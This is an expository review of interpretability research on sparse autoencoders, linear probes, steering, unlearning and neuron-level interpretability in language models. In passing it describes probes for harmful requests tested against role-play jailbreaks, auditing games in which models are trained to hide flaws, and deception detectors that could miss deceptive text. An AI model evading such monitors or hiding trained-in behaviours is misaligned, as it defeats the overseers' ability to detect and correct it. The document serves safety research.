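| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline achieved all these scores. The frozen decoder that did best at probing scored only 0.55 on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing. In 30 comparisons per test, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Still, these advantages are small for a method that is supposed to find a model's real concepts.

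The interpretability result is less damaging to sparse autoencoders than it looks. The test measures when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, but the soft-frozen baseline trains its encoder freely. The baseline's directions can also be partly learned, since a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6. The frozen encoder is a better null model for this test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

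The other results are harder to dismiss. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned component to about 0.31, the probing score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. They suggest that the size of the dictionary can inflate probing scores, since for almost any property, some of its tens of thousands of latents will match by chance.

### How reliable the scores are

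In May 2026, Chanin estimated the noise in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs and the source of the probing and editing tests above, by running each test five times on one unchanged SAE. If two SAEs are each tested only once, a difference between their scores is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035 on single-latent probing or 0.016 on interpretability. By that standard, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in probing could be noise, while the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in interpretability is probably real. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a different SAE and Korznikov and colleagues averaged their probing scores over three training runs.

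Two other tests in the collection did much worse. One measures whether deleting certain latents removes a bias from a probe, and the other measures whether deleting them damages one probe but not related ones. In some settings, SAEs scored lower on both tests the longer they trained. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on the bias test. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

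Probing was more reliable, as its scores on artificial data generally rose with the true quality of the SAE. A version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test. But when Chanin compared four variants of one type of SAE, only seven of 34 measurements clearly distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The study could not check the interpretability and editing tests against known answers, because its artificial data contained no language.

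A common reply to the critics is that newer SAEs will fix the faults of older ones. TopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that general and specific concepts can coexist. Some of these designs may be real improvements, but the tests are often too noisy to show it. Success on artificial data also doesn't guarantee success on a real model's activations. TopK found far more of the true directions in artificial data than its rivals did, but on Gemma's activations its frozen baselines were as competitive as those of the other designs.

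A weak test doesn't show that an SAE's latents are meaningless, as Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both note about their own results. If an SAE with partly random directions scores 0.87, a fully trained SAE's score of 0.90 is poor evidence that its latents represent concepts, but it isn't evidence that they don't.

The best evidence for latents comes from close study of individual ones. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other programming errors. Increasing its activation made Claude invent an error message for correct code, and decreasing it made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced if it had been correct. A latent that only detected certain words would not behave like this.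 The group chose its examples by hand, however, so they are not evidence about the millions of other latents in the same dictionaries. A latent used to detect deception would need equally thorough testing, including on deceptive texts that might fail to activate it.

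## Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against a model's true concepts, so several groups asked instead whether SAEs let people do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and announced that it was giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

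Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues judged usefulness by comparing a method with a strong baseline on a *downstream task*, a practical task you can describe without mentioning interpretability. Detecting requests for help with a crime qualifies, but finding latents that are easy to describe does not. SAEs didn't have to beat the baseline, because coming close while working in a clearly different way would also have been a good sign. The team reasoned that if SAEs will one day help people catch a deceptive model, even today's imperfect ones should make something new possible.

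### Why fewer concepts might generalise better

An ordinary linear probe is *dense*, meaning that it uses every number in the activation, about 3,500 of them in the model that the team studied. A *sparse probe* uses only a few of an SAE's latents. Its score for an activation $x$ is

$$s(x) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i f_i(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of latent $i$, as in the last section, and $S$ is a set of $k$ latents. To choose the set, a researcher can compare each latent's average strength on harmful and harmless prompts and keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences. Training on labelled examples then sets the constant $c$ and the multipliers $a_i$.

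An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and a sparse probe ignores almost all of the SAE's latents. A dense probe should therefore do at least as well on prompts like those in the training set. The team hoped the sparse probe would do better out of distribution.

The hypothetical age probe failed because it had learned to detect missing capitals. A dense probe for harmful prompts could easily fail in a similar way, since it combines thousands of numbers and can give weight to capitals as well as meaning. A probe that uses only two latents, one for violence and one for fraud, can't give weight to capitals. This argument assumes that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE has a good latent for each of them, and that the selection picks those latents rather than one for capitals.

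### Detecting harmful intent

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect harmful requests. The label described the user's intent, so a request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak disguised it so well that the model complied.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other sources and included some that sound toxic but are harmless. The team added jailbreaks, mostly instructions to play a role, to some of the harmful prompts, using four in training and two others in the out-of-distribution test. It also made harmless prompts that look harmful by pairing a harmful text with an innocent request, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test used different requests from those in training. In total, there were 4,046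 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts.

The team measured each probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

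The dense probe, on the residual stream at layer 20, scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that fitting it takes about 20 latents, though their detailed results show that five already closed most of the gap. Probes on multiple latents were also nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

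The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because the team had originally trained them on ordinary text, not on the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single latent then nearly matched the probe in some cases. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked no better than fine-tuning.

To test whether the SAEs were losing relevant information, the team also trained probes on their reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the AUC by only about 0.002 on new in-distribution prompts, but out of distribution it lowered the AUC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so the loss can't come from limiting them to a few latents. The reconstruction lacked some of the information the dense probe needed on out-of-distribution prompts.

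SAEs did help the team clean the data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the Alpaca prompts contained questions. It removed such clues before the final comparison, so the dense probe benefited from the SAE too. The episode also shows a weakness in the original argument, because a sparse probe can also rely on a misleading latent. Its advantage is that a person can inspect the latent and notice the problem.

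### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs had not found the concepts needed for an important task, although a linear probe had found a useful direction. They could not say why. Harmful intent may be too complicated or too vague to build from a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped. The SAEs may also have learned the right concepts badly, missed some of them, or represented misleading clues equally well. The team suspected a mixture of these causes. Better training might fix bad or missing latents, but it would not help if the concept has no simple form.

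The researchers called the results disheartening but said these alone did not justify changing direction. They also cited the known flaws of SAEs and negative results from other projects on probing, steering and unlearning. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines. They decided to explore other topics, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

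The team lowered the priority of SAE research but did not conclude that SAEs are useless or that nobody should work on them. It kept them as a tool, left open a return to the research, and thought it extremely hard to tell which of their flaws were permanent. It recommended that others study why SAEs fail at practical tasks and spend less effort on improving reconstruction. Only one of its reasons for lowering the priority was a direct test by the team. Linear probes did well in that test, and the team now thought they could monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

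### 113 datasets

A single task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

With plenty of clean data, they expected dense probes to win. They therefore looked for an advantage in four more difficult conditions:

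- *Scarce data*: the training set had between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- *Class imbalance*: between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- *Label noise*: up to half of the training labels were wrong.
- *Covariate shift*: the test examples were out of distribution, for instance because they were in another language.

Counting wins can make a new method look better than it is. With enough variants, one of them will beat the baseline on some datasets by luck, but nobody can know beforehand which one to use. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore started with five standard ways to train a probe on the activations and selected whichever probe did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the selected probe did better on the test data.

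Suppose the best standard probe has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. Choosing by validation AUC would favor the SAE probe and lower the test AUC by 0.02. Something similar happened with plentiful, balanced data, where an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, SAE probes were chosen for up to 40 datasets, but average performance still didn't improve.

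This method requires validation data that resemble the test data, so it would not work for label noise or covariate shift. For those cases, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe had no advantage on average with noisy labels, and it often generalised worse on the eight datasets with covariate shift. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. It did not activate on the French phrase.

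Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why a 2024 Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. That study used one dataset and took each latent's maximum activation over the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. On a random selection of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when they used the last token and 19.6% of the time when they used the maximum. The baselines still saw only the last token in both cases. When the researchers added a baseline that could learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

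Across eight SAE designs published over about 14 months, performance rose slightly, but this rise was much smaller than the variation within each design, so newer SAEs did not clearly help.

### How an encouraging result changed

The same two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in a post first titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!". On more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, they beat them on about 40% of the datasets. Kantamneni and Engels called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

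A note now at the top of the post withdraws that conclusion. The win rates may have been counted correctly, but they were a poor guide to practical value, because a method that wins 27% of the time helps only if someone can tell in advance when to use it. The post had also compared many SAEs on the test data and used the one that won most often. It gave the baselines a similar advantage by choosing the best of five on the test data. The later quiver test gave neither side this advantage.

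The examples that had most excited the researchers concerned faulty datasets. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and its activations conflicted with many of the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. CoLA labelled "Our love their." as grammatical, for example. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from CoLA's label in 25% of cases. In another dataset, a latent that supposedly distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing mostly responded to full stops, which were more common at the end of the AI texts.

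Ordinary logistic regression later led the researchers to both of the real faults that the SAEs had found in the data. For the AI texts, they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAEs kept one advantage on CoLA, where the single latent did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, though the two did about equally well overall.

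### Steering and unlearning

Probing only reads activations, but SAEs might be better at changing a model's behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench*, using two Gemma models and sets of 500 concepts. They took the concepts from lists of labels for SAE latents, which might have given SAEs an advantage. In the *steering* test, a method had to make the model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated request. Another language model gave each answer three separate marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while an answer that ignores the request scores 0.

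The table shows the averages and each method's AUC for *detecting* the concept in a text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and difference in means uses the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with a matching automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
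| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs and linear probes both did much worse than prompting at steering, and the probes scored lower than the SAEs. A direction that detects a concept very well can be useless for steering a model toward it. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved their detection score but not their steering score, so poor automatic labels explain much of the SAEs' weakness at detection but little of their weakness at steering.

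*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly make the model produce certain words, and few do both. Strengthening a latent that responded to "primary" made Gemma repeat the word "school". Strengthening one that promoted words about hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

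"SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features" tested each latent by strengthening it once and checking whether its expected words became more probable. On the larger Gemma model, keeping only the latents that did well gave steering scores of 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. LoRA had scored about 0.6 at both layers and prompting about 1.07. Part of the gain came from other differences between the two experiments, since the paper's SAEs already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the selection. The selection also removed the concepts whose latents did badly, whereas the other methods were scored on all the concepts.

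Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried improving the labels instead. They matched latents with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the best matches for each forum. For several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better. This shows how well SAEs can steer when they have a suitable latent, but not how often they have one. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less attractive for products than for research.

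The results for unlearning were mixed. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. In one case study, turning off the relevant latent left the probability of the right answer above 0.99. Setting it to about −20 raised the probability of a wrong answer above 0.99.

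On a wider set of questions, suppressing 10 to 50 latents could lower accuracy as much as RMU, the unlearning method that others later criticised as shallow. Suppressing latents harmed answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text less. It also left the knowledge in the weights, because it changed only the activations. Farrell and colleagues thought that SAEs, or the way of using them, would have to improve a great deal before this kind of unlearning could work.

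### What a probe can test

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the lesson that Smith and colleagues drew from their probes. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, a sparse probe might not generalise much better than a dense one. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that is a limitation of interpretability in general, not of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had similarly noted that even a model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage.

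A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post gave another possible reason. If a model's concept of harm differs slightly from the one in the researchers' labels, an SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would do worse than a probe trained on those labels. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, replied that the harmful-intent experiment was only one of his reasons. He said that SAEs had also failed several practical tests and had many known flaws, and that their few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovering things. He also thought harmful intent was important enough that the result counted against SAEs whatever its cause. He would have been content if SAEs had done slightly worse than linear probes, but he took the large gap as a sign that SAEs had failed to find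 the right concepts.

Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought that some counted against interpretability as a whole. In his view, when a simple method matches an SAE, the task was easier than it seemed, and fewer tasks may need interpretability. He would even consider an ordinary linear probe a non-interpretability method if people use it only to classify and never study the direction it finds.

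Marks is right about the sparse probes, which test both the SAE and the idea that fewer concepts generalise better at once. His objection does not apply to the probes on reconstructions. An SAE that left nothing out would have reproduced the activations exactly, and those probes would have done as well as the ordinary ones. The drop of about 0.04 to 0.05 out of distribution is therefore direct evidence of missing information, though it is too small to show that the whole approach is mistaken.

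Nanda's wider argument is persuasive, but the results behind it are not all independent. He was the senior author of the study of 113 datasets, Rajamanoharan worked on both that study and the DeepMind one, and Conmy, another member of the team, had worked on unlearning. *AxBench*, however, came from a separate group at Stanford. Nanda's team had also invested heavily in SAEs, so it had little reason to want them to fail.

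### Looking for something without knowing what

When researchers detect harmful intent, steer a model towards a topic or make it unlearn a subject, they name the concept at the start. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains most of the negative results. Researchers who know which concept they want can label examples or just write a prompt. Peng, Movva and colleagues consider SAEs most valuable when researchers don't know which concept matters, because the latents provide a long list of candidates to search.

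For example, a study led by Movva used an SAE to investigate what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained the SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as prompting a language model or grouping the texts by topic, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

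An unreliable latent does less harm when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, a detector built on it will miss them too. A researcher looking for hypotheses can label all the headlines for surprise without using the latent, then test whether surprise affects clicks. A wrong description of the latent will probably fail that test.

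Researchers used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model continued a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. It would have been hard to train a probe for this without first suspecting that the model was planning a particular word.

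Movva and others also used SAEs to audit data on which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Someone who had not thought to look for these preferences could easily have missed them.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the evidence well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were available. They also don't treat it as absolute, and they expect SAEs to get better at handling known concepts. Marks thinks discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He puts more weight on cases where researchers know what to look for but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model may tell people what it believes or what it thinks they believe,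 and in ordinary data the two usually match.

Marks and others had worked on a simpler case of this kind, in which a classifier guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used an SAE to identify the latents related to gender and remove their influence, without any data that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expects interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists.

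*Auditing games* test discovery more directly. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other researchers try to find it. SAEs seemed to do well in a game that Marks helped to run, but so did semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning and doesn't look inside the model. He took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. However, an outside auditor may not have access to the training data.

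## Whether single neurons can be understood after all

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they had found single neurons hard to understand. In 2026 several groups reported that most neurons can be understood after all, and one researcher who had helped produce the original evidence to the contrary said he had misread it.

People have used "polysemantic" to describe three different problems with neurons. A neuron may *fire on unrelated inputs*, such as texts about the Bible and texts about password cracking. It may also *contribute unrelated concepts* to the model's output. The "John" neuron has only the first problem, because it fires on both kinds of text but contributes the same name each time. Third, the network may *pack concepts arbitrarily*, putting two of them in one neuron only because they rarely occur together. Arbitrary packing would be the most discouraging, because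 there would be no reason to find for why a neuron responds to those particular things.

### Cat faces and car fronts

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To look for something these had in common, they adjusted images until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that the neuron was not detecting a subtle shared shape.

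Such neurons make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues attributed these mixed meanings to superposition, citing a car feature that appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. They hoped that researchers might one day "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders later tried to do.

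The cat and car neuron is good evidence that a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs, but it doesn't show why this happens. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. The network might store fewer concepts than it has neurons, but along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Rotating the activations would then separate the concepts without a larger dictionary. The network might also represent some concepts nonlinearly. A commenter on the post added that the neuron may track a single concept that is unfamiliar to the person studying it. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see a neuron respond to heat and to the mixing of two gases, and call it polysemantic, although it tracks entropy.

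### Five concepts in two numbers

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks really do store more concepts than they have room for. In its simplest demonstration, a network has to squeeze the strengths of five concepts, $x$, into two numbers, $h$, and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each concept's column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane. If the concepts are usually present, training gives the two most important ones arrows at right angles and drops the other three. If each concept is rarely present, the network keeps all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

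Suppose the arrows are about 1.2 long and $b$ is −0.45 for every concept. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, multiplying by $W^\top$ gives 1.45 for that concept, 0.45 for its two neighbours and −1.17 for the other two. Adding $b$ and turning negative values into zero leaves 1 for the first concept and 0 for the rest, which matches the input. But if the first and third concepts are present together, both come out as 0, and the second, which is absent, comes out as 0.45.

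The experiment proves that superposition can happen. The paper cautioned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. The two numbers in this example also have no activation function of their own, which makes them more like a tiny residual stream than like two MLP neurons. Another of the paper's toy networks did compute with its neurons in superposition, but it computed only the absolute value, a simple function.

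### The scores of 2023

Neurons in language models seemed harder to understand than those in image models. In the blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

In the same year, a project at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2. The descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. This count excludes neurons whose descriptions captured 45% of the variation, as well as neurons that GPT-4 described wrongly because it missed the pattern. The figure therefore depends on GPT-4's ability to describe neurons as well as on the neurons themselves, and it doesn't show whether the unexplained neurons responded to arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

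### Small circuits made of neurons

In many current language models, an MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, $r$. One of the sums first passes through SiLU, a smooth function that turns large negative values into almost nothing and so works as a gate. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector, $w_j$, to the stream in proportion to the result:

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot r)\,(u_j \cdot r), \qquad \text{MLP output} = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

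A *circuit* is a small part of a model that accounts for most of its performance on some task. If neurons mixed too many concepts to be understood individually, a circuit made of neurons should need far more units than one made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had suggested that it does, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that those comparisons used the entries of the MLP output instead of neurons. Each entry is a sum over all the neurons in the layer.

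Arora and colleagues tested circuits on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". Let $s$ be how strongly it prefers the right verb. A circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$\frac{s(\text{circuit}) - s(\text{nothing})}{s(\text{model}) - s(\text{nothing})}$$

where $s(\text{circuit})$ is the preference when every unit outside the circuit is held at its average activation, and $s(\text{nothing})$ is the preference when all the units are. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4.8 and nothing 1, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The group also did the reverse, holding the circuit at its average and leaving the rest of the model alone. This should give a value near 0, because otherwise the model could do the task without the circuit.

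Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output entries. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the group estimated each unit's influence more accurately. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the SAEs without the need to train a second network.

A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since each of the 200 neurons could still have several meanings. The researchers tested this with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 influential neurons for this question, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name capitals of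 other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable roles. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the group chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and left the other 234 out of its account.

### A retrained image model

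Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, made a much broader claim in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for arbitrary packing.

Cammarata starts with the car feature and the dog neurons, a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. They thought the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

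He also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with newer architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, while 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer were. This suggests that the original had a fixable training problem, rather than showing a general tendency of neural networks.

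His most informative test was to train versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, the smallest ones should have been the hardest to interpret. He found instead that their neurons represented broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against arbitrary packing in image classifiers, but language models have to represent far more than the contents of photographs.

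### What counts as one job

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions, so he treats each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar findings for models with up to trillions of parameters.

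Many of these jobs would each have looked like several under the older way of counting. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata uses the term *recursive generalization* for this process, in which a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. Someone who saw only the finished neuron's examples might well have thought they were unrelated.

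The 90% depends on several choices, and Cammarata is open about most of them. One is how much to count weak activations, since a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Another is whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. A third is how to count poles, since a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

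A bigger difficulty is that "related" is a matter of judgement, and an ingenious person can find a connection between almost any two topics. Researchers could test for this by showing raters pairs of topics, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and seeing whether they can tell which are which. If they can't, the raters are imagining the connections.

The 1.7% and 90% figures also can't be read as a rise, because they measure different things. The first is the share of neurons in GPT-2 whose activations an automatic description could predict fairly well. The second is the share of poles in a much newer model that seem to have one main function. Only a study that applied the same measure to both models could show how much the neurons themselves had changed.

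### Predicting when a neuron fires

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, so it doesn't give independent support for his essay.

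The group first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from the few that are strongly active at any moment. Someone trying to understand a neuron can therefore concentrate on its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computation the neuron was taking part in, based on which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Inputs that look unrelated can belong to the same computation, which changes what it means for a neuron to be polysemantic. The researchers still found some neurons that they regard as genuinely polysemantic.

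AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a language model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "western American states" would probably score almost as well as "Colorado", because random passages rarely mention any of those states.

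A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and substituted the predicted activations. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, but only where the neuron was highly active. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This works only if the description is at least partly right, so such a description is more convincing than a label that merely fits past examples.

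### What a neuron adds

Anthropic's two posts of November 2026 focus on a neuron's output. Since a neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, Shone and Dunlap asked what that vector represents in the rest of the model. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers an older worry that each layer might represent concepts in its own way.

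To put the vectors into words, they used the *J-lens*, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to express. It estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a later refinement that drops some positions because their noise had been corrupting the average.

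The 1% figure covers only concepts that the tool can put into words, and only one moment at a time. A neuron that added one concept in legal texts and another in recipes would not count toward it unless it added both at once. "John" is a single concept only if a shared name is enough, since a Gospel writer and a piece of software have nothing else in common. The result is strong evidence that neurons rarely add unrelated concepts at the same time, and it is compatible with all the older evidence that they fire on unrelated inputs.

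In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful, a standard that sparse autoencoders had trouble meeting. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and what they added to the output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar texts did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart from before fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had put into a model.

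Trained classifiers usually beat neurons at detection, just as linear probes had usually beaten SAEs. But neurons need no training and introduce no reconstruction error, so there is a good case for making them the baseline that any new dictionary must beat.

### More neurons for each token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons must stay on for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

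Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many as the smallest did. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of *dense* models, which use all their neurons on every token.

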